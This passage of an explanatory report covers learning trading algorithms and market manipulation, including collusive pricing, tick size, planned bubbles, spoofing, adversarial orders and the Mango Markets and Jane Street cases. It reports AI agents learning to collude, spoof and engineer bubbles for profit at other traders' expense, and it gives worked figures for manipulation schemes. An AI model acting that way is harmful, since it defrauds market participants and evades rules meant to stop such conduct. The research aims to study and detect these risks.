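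At higher prices, the gain from undercutting is larger relative to this noise, so the programs learn to undercut at first. The average price falls for roughly the first 20,000 customers, then levels off because the gain from another cut has shrunk and the programs are exploring less. The rival's changing prices also make learning harder. When the researchers fixed one dealer's price at 5, the other usually learned to charge 4.9, but the average across runs took about 46,000 customers to reach that price.

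However, Q-learning does not always push prices up. In an earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard reports that a learning dealer with no competitors charges less than the profit-maximizing price.

A firm could fix the problem by making its program explore more, and prices are much more competitive if exploration never falls below a certain level. To test whether a firm would want to do this, Colliard and colleagues changed one dealer's settings and kept the other's fixed. None of the alternative settings raised the first dealer's profit by a statistically significant amount. A program that explores longer undercuts its rival more often, but the rival then earns nothing, tries other prices and eventually lowers its price too, after which both earn less. They also found that a rational, forward-looking dealer would have no reason to keep undercutting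 a learning program, because this would lead to the same result.

This makes it harder to dismiss the high prices as a mistake. A firm that knows how the programs react has a reason not to compete, much as it would in a cartel, even though the programs do not intend to punish anyone.

### More dealers and better-informed customers

Adding dealers narrows the spread. Colliard and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to ten programs, and the price moved gradually towards the competitive level. Ten dealers who all charge 5 earn about 0.06 each per customer, while one who undercuts the rest still earns 0.59, so the benefit of undercutting is much easier to detect.

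In the standard theory of this game, by contrast, two dealers are enough for full competition, so a third doesn't narrow spreads further. Colliard and colleagues note that the gradual decline matches data from Canada, where Brogaard and Garriott found in 2019 that spreads on shares narrowed gradually as new high-frequency market makers entered. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the Canadian firms used learning programs. Spreads also narrow gradually with entry in Cartea and colleagues' model, where the best quote doesn't always get the trade, even if every dealer is fully rational.

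The programs overcharge less when customers are better informed about what a share is worth. Colliard and colleagues ran a version in which customers bought just as often at each price, but their decisions no longer depended on the share's value. The competitive price then drops to 2, since dealers need no protection against informed buyers. The programs did charge less, but their average profit per trade went up. Informed customers buy fewer of the worthless shares that bring a dealer its biggest profits. This makes profits vary less, so the programs learn more easily that undercutting is profitable. The overcharge should be worst for risky assets about which few traders have private information.

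The programs also reacted unevenly to changes in risk. After training the programs, the researchers widened the gap between the share's two possible values from 4 to 7 for 1,000 customers, which increased the potential losses from selling to informed buyers. Within a few hundred customers, the programs' mark-up over the average value rose from about 3 to almost 4, and it came down only gradually afterwards. When the researchers instead narrowed the gap to 1, the mark-up didn't change. Lower profits reduce a program's profit estimate for its current price until the estimate for some higher price exceeds it, and the program switches. Higher profits only raise the estimate for the current price, so a program that has stopped exploring keeps that price and can't discover that a lower one would now earn more.

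Overcharging was also greater in situations that the programs met less often. In a version with two customers in a row, a purchase by the first makes it more likely that the share is worth 4. Competitive dealers would then raise their price from 2.8 to 3.4, but the programs raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80. They had to learn separately what to charge after each possible outcome of the first trade, so they had fewer trials for each.

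### Tick size

The tick size is the smallest amount by which two quotes can differ. A large tick can keep spreads wide, because a dealer has to give up a large part of its margin to undercut its rivals.

In Cartea and colleagues' model, each market maker chooses a half-spread between 0 and 2, which is the amount it charges above the middle price. The lower quote usually wins the customer, but not always, because orders reach the exchange with random delays. If two dealers choose a₁ and a₂, the first earns on average

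a₁ × e^(−μa₁) / (e^(−μa₁) + e^(−μa₂))

where μ (mu) sets how reliably the lower quote wins. With μ = 2 and a tick of 1, the only half-spreads worth choosing are 1 and 2, and the first dealer's profits are:

| | Rival chooses 1 | Rival chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First dealer chooses 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| First dealer chooses 2 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Both dealers choosing 2 is a Nash equilibrium, because a dealer who switched to 1 would get 0.88 instead of 1.00. Both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching to 2. Cartea and colleagues call it tacit collusion when dealers end up in an equilibrium more profitable than the most competitive one. They argue that this also involves punishment, since a program whose rival starts to undercut will gradually learn to undercut as well.

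The half-spread the programs reach depends on where they start. With two simple learning methods, Cross learning and EXP3, about 76% of starting points led to a half-spread of 1 and the rest to 2. When the lower quote won less reliably (μ about 1.4), only 27% of starting points led to a half-spread of 1.

A smaller tick limits how much these programs can overcharge. With μ = 2, the paper's formula gives a widest equilibrium half-spread of 2 for a tick of 1, 1.5 for a tick of 0.5 and 1.1 for a tick of 0.1. Dealers who could choose any half-spread would compete down to 1. With a small tick, the programs still often miss the most competitive equilibrium, but customers pay only slightly more when they do. The limit applies to a version of Q-learning that updates its estimates for every action, including those it did not take, but not to ordinary Q-learning, which often settled on half-spreads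 wider than any equilibrium.

Smaller ticks also slow learning, and Colliard and colleagues found that this can outweigh the benefit. When they cut the tick from 1 to 0.1 and left exploration unchanged, the spread widened. Each program had 139 prices to test instead of 13, so it explored each one about 90 times instead of about 960. When they increased exploration to keep the number of trials per price constant, smaller ticks narrowed the spread, as normally expected.

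American regulators have begun to cut the tick from one cent to half a cent for some stocks, according to HEC Paris. The experiments suggest that firms would need to retrain their learning programs for the new tick, and that customers could lose from the change if they don't. Evidence from real exchanges is more favorable to smaller ticks. *Tick Size Wars* reports that trading costs fell when some exchanges cut their ticks below those of their competitors, and fell most for stocks whose spreads the old tick had kept wide. *Not Too Big, Not Too Small?* (Wu, Foley and Svec, 2024) examined tick increases and decreases on a crypto exchange and also found the largest effects where the tick had constrained the spread. Ordinary price competition can explain both results, so they provide little evidence about learning dealers.

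### How far this applies to real markets

Heavily traded shares have many market makers and a public order book, which are among the conditions that weaken the overcharge. Colliard and colleagues' dealers quote without seeing each other's prices, more like dealers in a bond market when a customer privately asks a few of them for prices. On an exchange, a program can read the best quote and beat it by one tick, so it has less to learn. But it can also detect when a rival undercuts, which makes punishment easier, and the product-pricing programs in Calvano's experiments kept prices high even though they could observe each other's prices.

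Time is a bigger obstacle for programs that learn on a live exchange. If learning to compete takes billions of trades, as HEC Paris suggests, each billion would take about 40 years in a share that trades 100,000 times a day, and the market would change long before then.

New competitors may lower prices less than the ten-dealer experiment suggests, because all the programs in that experiment learned together from the start. A firm that enters later faces programs that have mostly stopped exploring. If it is the only newcomer and understands how they react, it may prefer to share in the high prices. Several newcomers would also have to compete with each other, which should make high prices harder to sustain.

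*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cont and Xiong as another example of collusion in market making. The dealers in that study also use reinforcement learning, but they bear the cost of holding inventory and face no better-informed customers, so the result does not depend on the details of one game. It is less clear how much the result depends on the learning method. Colliard and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for more complex algorithms, but they cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which a different kind of learner, called actor-critic, learned to undercut Q-learning and earned less as a result.

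All this evidence that learning programs widen spreads comes from simulations. Studies of real trading data have mostly found that automation narrows them. Aldridge cites 2011 work by Hendershott and co-authors, which found that algorithmic trading reduced spreads, and the Canadian study suggests the same. But these studies measure algorithmic or high-frequency trading as a whole, and until recently most such programs followed fixed rules. The studies therefore don't show whether learning algorithms widen spreads.

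Colliard and colleagues suggest looking in real data for patterns such as spreads that widen quickly when risk rises and narrow slowly when it falls, or quotes that move too far after a trade and then partly reverse. Researchers found such reversals long before learning programs existed and usually attribute them to the costs of processing orders and holding inventory. A more convincing test would compare spreads before and after a known dealer switched to a learning program, but firms do not normally publish the records this would require.

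## How trading agents manipulate prices and exploit one another

A trader who buys and then sells gains nothing from price impact alone, so manipulation within a single market depends on how other traders react. Some buy because the price has risen, some read the order book for hints about the next price move, and some programs respond to trades in ways an outsider can predict. People have profited from all three reactions in real markets, and learning agents have profited from the first two in simulations.

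### Why starting a bubble can pay

Positive-feedback traders buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. They include trend-following funds and investors who must sell when losses reduce their collateral. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990), De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that a well-informed trader who expects positive-feedback traders to buy may profit most by buying before they do, which drives the price further from the asset's true value.

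An example with invented figures shows when this is profitable. Each unit bought raises the price by $1, each unit sold lowers it by $1, and everyone trades at the price reached at the end of the round. Five agents buy 2 units each, hold them for a round and then sell. Followers buy 0.8 units for every dollar the price rose in the previous round, and sell 0.8 units for every dollar it fell.

| Round | Agents | Followers | Price above true value |
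|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy 10 | wait | $10.00 |
| 2 | hold | buy 8 | $18.00 |
| 3 | sell 10 | buy 6.4 | $14.40 |
| 4 | finished | sell 2.88 | $11.52 |
| 5 | finished | sell 2.30 | $9.22 |
| Later | finished | sell the rest | falls to zero |

The agents buy at $10 above the true value and sell at $14.40 above it, so together they make $44. The followers lose $144, and the other $100 goes to the market maker.

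The profit depends on how strongly the followers react. If they buy f units for each dollar of the last price rise, the agents earn $10 × (f + f² − 1) on each unit, which is positive only if f is above about 0.62. When f is 0.5, the agents lose $2.50 a unit.

It also depends on nobody correcting the price. Suppose arbitrageurs who know the true value sell 5 units in round 2. The price reaches only $13, the followers buy just 2.4 units in round 3, and the agents have to sell at $5.40 and lose $46. A bubble can therefore form only if arbitrageurs cannot sell enough, for instance because they have little capital or because their lenders pull out if the price rises further before it falls.

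### Agents that plan ahead

In their second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji model a market of this kind with three groups of traders: positive-feedback investors, constrained arbitrageurs, and a few informed speculators, each large enough to influence the price. In the simulations, the speculators are learning agents.

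These agents are more elaborate than the Q-learning programs in the collusion experiments, which Goldstein calls "reactive" because they only respond to past results. The new agents have some built-in structure for anticipating how events will develop, which he calls "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning". They can take into account that a purchase now will change the situation in which they trade later. Reactive Q-learning also gives weight to future profits, but it can learn the value of each step only by completing the whole sequence by chance. In the example, a purchase in round 1 earns nothing until round 3, when an agent receives $1.76 if it bought alone and $8.80 if all five bought.

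In Goldstein's account, the strategy begins with a real increase in an asset's value. The agents buy together and push the price above the new value, and momentum traders join in as it rises. The agents then sell, and the price returns to the true value. In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes this coordinated selling as producing a "crash-like reversal". The agents profit from both the rise and the fall, at the momentum traders' expense. They can also reverse the strategy by selling first to create a negative bubble, in which the price is too low, and buying back afterwards.

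An outsider would find this sequence hard to recognize because it starts with real news. The first purchases look like those of any trader who has learned that an asset is worth more. The experimenters set the asset's true value, so they can see that the agents push the price past it, but a regulator would have to estimate that value.

### Why the plan should fail, and what holds it together

Dou identifies two obstacles that make such a plan harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. One is time inconsistency, which means that once a large bubble has formed, the agents no longer have an incentive to follow their original plan. In the example, each agent earns its $8.80 only if all five wait until round 3. If one agent sells its 2 units in round 2, it gets $16 above true value for each and earns $12, while the four that wait earn $5.60 each. If all five sell in round 2, the price falls to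 $8 and each loses $4, so an agent that expected this would never have bought.

The other obstacle is weak punishment. In the simpler price-trigger collusion, traders punish a suspected cheat by trading aggressively, but Dou notes that a deviation is hard to penalize if no large bubble appears. If one agent stays out of the joint buying and no bubble forms, the price is close to the true value and that agent holds no overpriced units. It therefore loses nothing if the others sell their holdings.

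In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which they discovered in training without communication or shared intent. A single price limit could not enforce a plan with several stages, because the same price may be normal at one stage and a sign of cheating at another. The rules have to link several tests, so that an agent joins the next stage only if the price so far is consistent with everyone having kept to the plan. Goldstein says only that the mechanism resembles the earlier price triggers and that those triggers alone could not sustain the bubble.

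In the example, such tests could detect one agent's failure to buy. If that happens, the price after round 1 is $8 above true value instead of $10. The followers then react to a smaller rise, so the price after round 2 is $14.40 above true value instead of $18, and the shortfall grows from $2 to $3.60. Strong feedback trading makes the bubble more profitable and, at least in this example, makes a missing buyer easier to notice.

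### How strong the evidence on bubbles is

According to Dou's abstract, the destabilizing strategies appear "when feedback trading is strong" and significantly amplify market fragility. Goldstein also reports greater fragility and higher volatility. Neither account quantifies the increase or how strong the feedback trading has to be, so nobody can compare the simulated followers with the trend-following in an actual market, a comparison that would determine how much the result matters. The threshold of 0.62 in the example above follows from its invented market and should not be applied to a real one.

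The experiment's conditions also favor the agents, since there are only a few speculators and arbitrageurs have limited means. More speculators would make selling early more tempting. If ten agents bought one unit each in the example, an early seller would earn $7 a unit instead of $6, while the planned profit would still be $4.40.

There is good evidence that informed investors ride bubbles, meaning they hold overpriced assets while prices are still rising. Brunnermeier and Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held large positions in technology stocks while prices rose around 2000, and cut their holdings of individual stocks before those stocks fell. This supports the assumption that well-informed traders do not always correct a price they know to be wrong. It does not show that the funds started the bubble or coordinated their selling, and the decisions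 were made by people rather than AI agents.

Learning traders can also dampen bubbles. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) trained reinforcement-learning traders on different mixtures of normal markets and bubbles, and those that saw more bubbles in training were better at suppressing them. The experiment generated its bubbles with a separate mechanism, not yet calibrated to historical prices, and ended them with a time limit. It therefore tested how agents respond to an existing bubble, whereas Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether agents will create one. The two results are compatible because an agent rewarded for profit will trade against a bubble if the price is about to fall, and with it if enough other traders have yet to follow.

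*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes a similar point in a scenario about AI agents trading in a smart electricity grid. Agents that imitate each other amplify a price move in the short term, while agents that trade on fundamental value pull the price back over a longer period. Together they can produce a single bubble or a turbulent series of them, even if no agent tries to manipulate the market. A bubble in a market of learning agents would therefore be poor evidence of manipulation by itself.

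### False orders and the order book

Spoofing works on traders who forecast prices from the waiting orders. A common measure is the imbalance of the book:

imbalance = (shares in buy orders − shares in sell orders) / (shares in all orders)

In the order book at the start of this report, 1,000 shares are waiting in buy orders and 800 in sell orders, so the imbalance is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. If someone adds buy orders for 3,000 shares, it rises to 3,200/4,800, or about 0.67. The imbalance usually helps predict the price, because people who post large buy orders want to buy, and the price tends to rise when many of them are waiting. A program that has learned this pattern from past data will raise its price forecast. If the trader who posted the 3,000 shares intends to cancel, the forecast is too high and the program pays too much.

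Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan built a simulated market to study this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). Some of its traders ignored the order book. Others used a method called heuristic belief learning, which looks at which recent orders traded and which did not, and estimates how likely a new order at each price is to trade. In a simplified version, a buyer estimates this chance as

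successful orders / (successful orders + failed orders)

where an order counts as failed if it offered at least as much as the buyer is considering and still did not trade. Suppose that 6 orders succeeded at a certain price and 4 failed, which gives a chance of 60%. If a spoofer adds 10 orders that do not trade, the estimate drops to 6/20, or 30%, and the buyer concludes that it must offer more.

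Wang and Wellman let traders choose whether to read the order book and looked for stable mixtures, in which no trader would gain by switching. Without a spoofer, reading the book was worthwhile, and book readers were common in most of these mixtures. When the researchers added a spoofer, it could push the price in the intended direction. Once traders could choose again, knowing that spoofing was possible, fewer of them read the book, and the total gains from trade generally fell. But in most versions of the market, some traders kept reading the book because the information was worth more to them than what they lost to spoofing, so the market could still be manipulated.

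Traders who ignore the order book are safe from spoofing, but they lose the information in honest orders. In a 2021 extension with Christopher Hoang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Wang and Wellman tried a less drastic defense, hiding some of the best price levels in the book from everyone. This made spoofing much less effective but also made honest orders less informative. They also tested traders that read the book but ignored orders at suspicious prices.

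Wang and Wellman's results show that trading programs can be victims of spoofing, but not that a program would start spoofing without being programmed to, because the spoofer in their market followed a script.

### Whether an agent learns to spoof unprompted

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas, derives conditions under which a market maker's learning program will manipulate the order book. When the market maker has bought more shares than it wants, the program can add buy orders of its own. A book that looks full of buy orders attracts buyers, so the program can sell the extra shares sooner. But if somebody trades against the added orders, the market maker ends up with even more shares.

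The tactic is profitable if the expected gain from the extra orders exceeds the expected loss. Suppose they raise the chance of a sale from 30% to 50%, and a sale is worth $1 to the market maker. The average gain is 20 cents. If the extra orders have a 10% chance of trading, they are worth posting as long as the unwanted shares would cost the market maker less than $2. Cartea and his co-authors found that programs manipulate the book more often when the market maker is more tolerant of the risk of holding shares. They treat spoofing as the special case in which the market maker would prefer the manipulative orders not to trade.

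They then checked these conditions against Nasdaq order-book data and concluded that a program could learn to manipulate that market. When two learning market makers traded in the model, they could learn to coordinate their manipulation. The Nasdaq result shows that the opportunity exists, but not that any program has taken it. A program that did would change how other traders respond to the order book.

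David Byrd ran a more direct test in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognize its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a simple reinforcement learner whose only reward was profit. It learned to spoof on its own because spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Finally, he used the recognition program to reduce the learner's reward whenever its behavior looked like spoofing. The learner stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

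So an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof without being told to, provided that it can post and cancel orders and that enough other traders respond to the order book. It posts certain orders and later cancels them because its estimates of future profit are higher when it does, and nothing in it corresponds to a wish to deceive. This complicates any law that defines spoofing by intent. Byrd's remedy is encouraging, but the recognition program learned from only one kind of spoofing, and an agent rewarded for profit might find another kind that the program misses.

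At a conference in May 2026, Thierry Foucault also warned that self-learning algorithms may learn to manipulate prices even if nobody codes them to, according to the transcript of the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He cited the experiment with learning dealers, which found uncompetitive prices but did not test manipulation. He also said that he and his co-authors could easily describe what their programs did but found it very hard to predict or explain. This makes it difficult to write rules for such programs in advance, whether the rules target manipulation or uncompetitive pricing.

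Spoofing is common enough in real markets that courts have dealt with it repeatedly. In 2015, for example, an American jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia, who had hired a programmer to write software that posted and cancelled large orders within a fraction of a second. A person designed that strategy, and the public record contains no comparable case of a program that learned to spoof by itself.

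### Two day traders and a predictable program

Traders can exploit a program whose actions they can predict, even if its forecasts are never wrong. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately worked out how a program run by Timber Hill, part of the American firm Interactive Brokers, set prices for thinly traded shares in Oslo. The program changed its price by the same amount after each trade, regardless of the trade's size.

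An invented example shows why this was a mistake. Suppose that the program raises its price by 10 cents after every purchase. A trader who buys 100 shares three times pays $10.00, $10.10 and $10.20 a share, and the price is then $10.30. Selling all 300 shares at once at that price makes a profit of $60, before paying the spread. Under Kyle's rule, where the price moves in proportion to the size of the order, the large sale would have lowered the price by as much as the three purchases raised it.

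Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl proved in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) that if trades have a lasting effect on the price and that effect does not change over time, it must be proportional to the size of the trade to prevent anyone from making money by trading back and forth. Uniswap's pricing formula avoids the problem in a different way. Leaving fees aside, a purchase from the pool costs the same whether the customer makes it in one step or several, so splitting it up gains nothing.

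An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Veiby's lawyer had argued that knowing how a computer would change its prices did not make his client responsible for what the computer did. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

Their case is the clearest real example of traders exploiting a trading program's predictable behavior, though the traders were human and the program followed fixed rules. A learning agent could plausibly find the same flaw, because it would only have to learn that several small purchases followed by a large sale tend to make money. A learning program may also be exploited. Once its exploration has faded, it responds to the same situation in the same way every time, so a rival that can experiment with it cheaply can learn to take advantage of its responses. The pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes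 and De Losso tested had this weakness.

### Fooling a price forecast

Other researchers look for weaknesses that developers may not know about in their forecasting models. An adversarial example is an input with a small change calculated to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. Researchers first found them in image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to see can make a model mistake one object for another.

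In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Micah Goldblum and three co-authors trained models to forecast short-term price moves from the state of the order book, then calculated small sets of additional orders that would change the forecasts. Unlike someone editing a picture, an attacker on an exchange can change the data only by placing orders that they can afford and that might trade, so the researchers limited the size and cost of the orders. They also looked for patterns of orders that would work at many different moments and against models whose details the attacker did not know.

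In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Elior Nehemya and co-authors studied a different attack, in which the attacker alters the price data that reaches the victim's program and posts no orders. They calculated one small disturbance in advance and added it to recorded market data that neither they nor the models had seen. It misled three trading algorithms, including in tests where the attacker had no access to the model's inner workings. This attack requires a break-in, so ordinary computer security protects against it. Misleading orders are harder to guard against because anyone may post an order.

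Both studies used recorded data, which makes the attacks look more effective than they would be in a live market. There, other traders would respond to the added orders and change the order book again before the victim's program acted. The victim's firm would probably also combine the forecast with other signals and limits on position size. The studies show that forecasting models have this weakness, but they provide little evidence of how much money anyone could make from it.

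Trading agents can also mislead one another through information outside the order book. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* points to research on sentiment manipulation, in which learning agents influence the sentiment that other agents detect in the market's information sources. An agent that trades on news or social media posts would be exposed to this even if it didn't use order book data.

### Learning that market stress is profitable

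In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that trading models might learn that market stress gives them more opportunities to profit, and act to make it more likely, without the people in charge intending it or knowing about it. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* connects this concern to chatbots, which sometimes make up information because their training rewarded answers that people liked. The analogy is loose, because a chatbot that does this scores well without doing what its developers wanted, whereas a trading agent that profits from stress is doing exactly what its reward measures, and that reward leaves out the harm to other people.

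The committee described a risk but did not report any case of it. The bubble experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji comes closest to demonstrating it, because its agents learned to create price swings and profit from them. But they learned to exploit followers in a market for one asset. The simulation did not include losses at other firms or a shortage of buyers across markets, which are also part of what the Bank means by stress.

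Whether an agent can learn to cause volatility depends largely on how it is trained. An agent trained on recorded prices can learn that volatile days are profitable, but not how to cause one, because its actions don't change the recorded prices. It could learn this only in a live market or in a simulator where other traders respond to its orders. Learning it in a live market would be difficult, because the agent's orders would have to be large enough to affect prices, and severe stress is so rare that the agent would have few chances to connect its own trades with what followed. A simulator gives it many more chances, because it can produce a thousand crises overnight. Firms have good reasons to train agents in simulators, including to prepare them for a crisis, but this training could also teach an agent how to start one.

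## Manipulation across linked exchanges

A trader can profit from pushing up a price on one exchange, even if nobody else buys in response, by holding a position on another exchange that gains value when that price rises. The trader loses money on the purchases but makes more on the other position.

### Why a losing trade can pay

Suppose a trader buys 100,000 shares and raises the price by $1 in the process. The extra cost rises from almost nothing for the first share to $1 for the last, so it averages $0.50 per share. The trader also holds a derivative, a contract whose payment depends on the share price. It covers 500,000 shares and settles while the price is still $1 too high, so it pays an extra $500,000. The price then falls back, and the trader sells the shares at the old price, losing $50,000. The scheme makes $450,000 overall.

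The general case is simple if impact is linear, as in Kyle's model. Buying Q shares raises the price by λQ and loses λQ²/2, and a derivative on D shares gains λQD:

profit = λQD − λQ²/2 = λQ (D − Q/2)

The scheme is therefore profitable whenever the derivative covers more than half as many shares as the trader buys. Profit is highest when the trader buys as many shares as the derivative covers. In the example, buying 500,000 shares would raise the price by $5 and earn $1.25 million. The maximum profit grows with the square of D, so doubling the derivative position quadruples it.

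The impact coefficient λ affects the threshold only when trading has a cost. If buying and reselling a share costs c in spread and fees, D must exceed Q/2 + c/λ. In the example, a cost of two cents a share adds only 2,000 shares to the threshold, but it would add 200,000 in a market a hundred times as liquid.

The threshold also depends on how the price comes back down. In the example, the price falls before the trader sells, and the sale doesn't push it lower. If the sale moves the price as much as the purchase did, the trader sells at an average of $0.50 below the old price, the loss doubles, and D must exceed Q. If the price stays up until the trader's own sale brings it down, the trader breaks even on the shares, and even a small derivative position is profitable.

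Many measurements of large orders suggest that price impact grows with the square root of order size. If so, the average premium is two-thirds of the final rise instead of half, so D must exceed two-thirds of Q. Small purchases also become more effective, because a quarter of the shares produces half the price move.

### Where the second position comes from

Futures and options on a share or an index settle against the prices of the underlying shares, so a trader who moves those prices can profit from the derivatives. A trader can also profit through an exchange-traded fund, because arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of the shares it holds. Someone who already owns many fund units can push up the prices of those shares and sell the units at the raised price.

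Other contracts settle against a benchmark, a published price that an administrator calculates from a sample of trades. Zhang (2019) points out that the volume of contracts tied to a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades that determine it. A trader may therefore need to move prices only in a small market to change the payments on a much larger volume of contracts.

Electricity markets have a similar link. Financial traders can buy power a day ahead and sell it back in real time without owning a power station. They can also hold transmission rights, which pay out according to price differences between locations. *Electricity Virtual Bidding Strategy Via Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control Method* (2023) cites work by Birge and co-authors in which large traders could lose money on power but gain more than they lost on transmission rights.

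### What makes the scheme fail

The calculation assumes that the trader bought the derivative at a fair price. In practice, buying exposure to 500,000 shares raises the derivative's price, unless the derivatives market is much larger than the share market. Dealers who suspect manipulation will also charge more or refuse to trade in that size, and an exchange can cap D directly by limiting positions.

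The false price must also last until the derivative settles, so informed traders have to bring the price back before then to defeat the scheme. Suppose they sell 60,000 shares while the manipulator buys 100,000. The price rises by only $0.40, but the manipulator still profits, gaining $200,000 on the derivative and losing $20,000 on the shares.

Averaging the settlement price over time makes manipulation less profitable. Suppose a manipulator raises the price by $1 for three minutes of a 30-minute averaging window, at a cost of $50,000. The average rises by $0.10, so a derivative position covering 500,000 shares gains $50,000 and the manipulator only breaks even. A manipulator can spread purchases over the whole window, but holding the price up for longer usually costs more. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) studied how to calculate a benchmark when traders can profit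 by distorting it. They found that if the administrator can't stop traders from splitting their orders, the best simple unbiased rule is an average that weights each price by the amount traded.

### Crypto lending and Mango Markets

Crypto lending creates the same incentive without a derivative. A borrower deposits tokens as collateral, and a program on a blockchain lends against their current price. The program gets this price from a feed, called an oracle, which may rely on a small market. If the program lends half the value of the collateral, tokens worth $100,000 support a loan of $50,000. An owner who temporarily quadruples the quoted price can borrow $200,000, keep the money and abandon the tokens. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) proves that this attack works in a formal model of decentralized finance (DeFi) lending. The paper notes that the program cannot enforce repayment,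 so the lenders bear the loss.

Some attackers need hardly any money of their own because they use flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), using a single transaction also protects the attacker from price changes along the way. A feed that averages prices over time is a good defense against flash loans, since the false price exists only for an instant. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites work by Angeris and Chitra on how much liquidity a market needs for such averages to make manipulation unprofitable. However, an average reacts late to a real fall in price, and the program then lends too much against collateral that has already lost value.

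In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform where customers could trade and borrow. He used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the platform's own token, MNGO, then bought MNGO on other exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. This gave one account a huge paper profit, which Mango accepted as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed other customers' deposits against it. He devised the scheme himself, rather than a learning program discovering it, and publicly called it a highly profitable trading strategy.

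A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge vacated his convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge vacated the convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. To justify the district, the government relied on a Manhattan vendor that helped detect the trades and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who couldn't withdraw tokens, but the judge found that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg had done, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). The wire fraud charge failed because he had made no material false statement to Mango.

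The ruling did not establish that the trades were lawful. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that the judge considered the evidence of a manipulative device sufficient. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge treated what Mango's code allowed as relevant to Eisenberg's conduct on Mango, but assessed his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. The decision left prosecutors free to consider a new trial on the vacated charges, and no appeal court is known to have ruled on the case.

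### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

The largest recent case concerns Jane Street, an American trading firm. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four of the firm's companies of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) summarizes the allegations, which cover 18 index-option expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025.

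*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) analyzes trading on 17 January 2024 in detail. That day, turnover in Bank Nifty options, converted into the equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times the turnover in the shares themselves. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares in the index. Many option traders therefore relied on a price set in a much smaller market.

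A crore is ten million rupees, so ₹4,370 crore was about $515 million at the exchange rate of July 2025. The order describes these trades:

| Time | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore | It built a position of ₹32,115 crore that would gain if the index fell |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | It sold nearly everything, at a loss | It closed part of the position and let the rest expire at a profit |

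The Bank Nifty index had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of shares and futures in the six largest banks, and the index rose by 1.3%. SEBI alleges that the buying artificially lowered the price of betting on a fall. The firm made ₹735 crore (about $87 million) on Bank Nifty options that day.

In the earlier example, a false price raised the payment from a derivative that the trader already held. Here the firm allegedly used a false price to acquire the derivative on better terms. If it built both positions at the same steady pace, it would have acquired the options when the price distortion was, on average, half its final size. To profit, it would then have needed options covering more than Q shares instead of Q/2. The options position was 7.3 times the share position, so the scheme would have been profitable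 by a wide margin. SEBI alleges that on three of the 18 days the firm used a method closer to the first example, trading heavily near the close to move the level at which its options settled.

SEBI's price-impact figures are good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but they do not measure how much lower the index would have been without its purchases. For each purchase, the regulator calculated how far the price was above or below the previous trade, then added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, Jane Street's total was +₹1,653 and the rest of the market's was −₹1,659, even though the share cost about ₹1,000 and fell by only ₹6 during the morning. A buyer who keeps paying the asking price while others sell at the lower bid can build up such a total from the spread alone.

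Jane Street denied manipulation before India's securities tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). In July 2025, it had told its staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage. The direction of the trades fits this explanation. If eager customers push option prices too high relative to the shares, an arbitrageur will buy shares and use options to bet against the index. But an arbitrageur would normally make the two positions about the same size. An options position 7.3 times the size of the share position leaves a large bet on a falling index. That bet is legal by itself, so the dispute is about whether the firm bought shares to get better terms on it.

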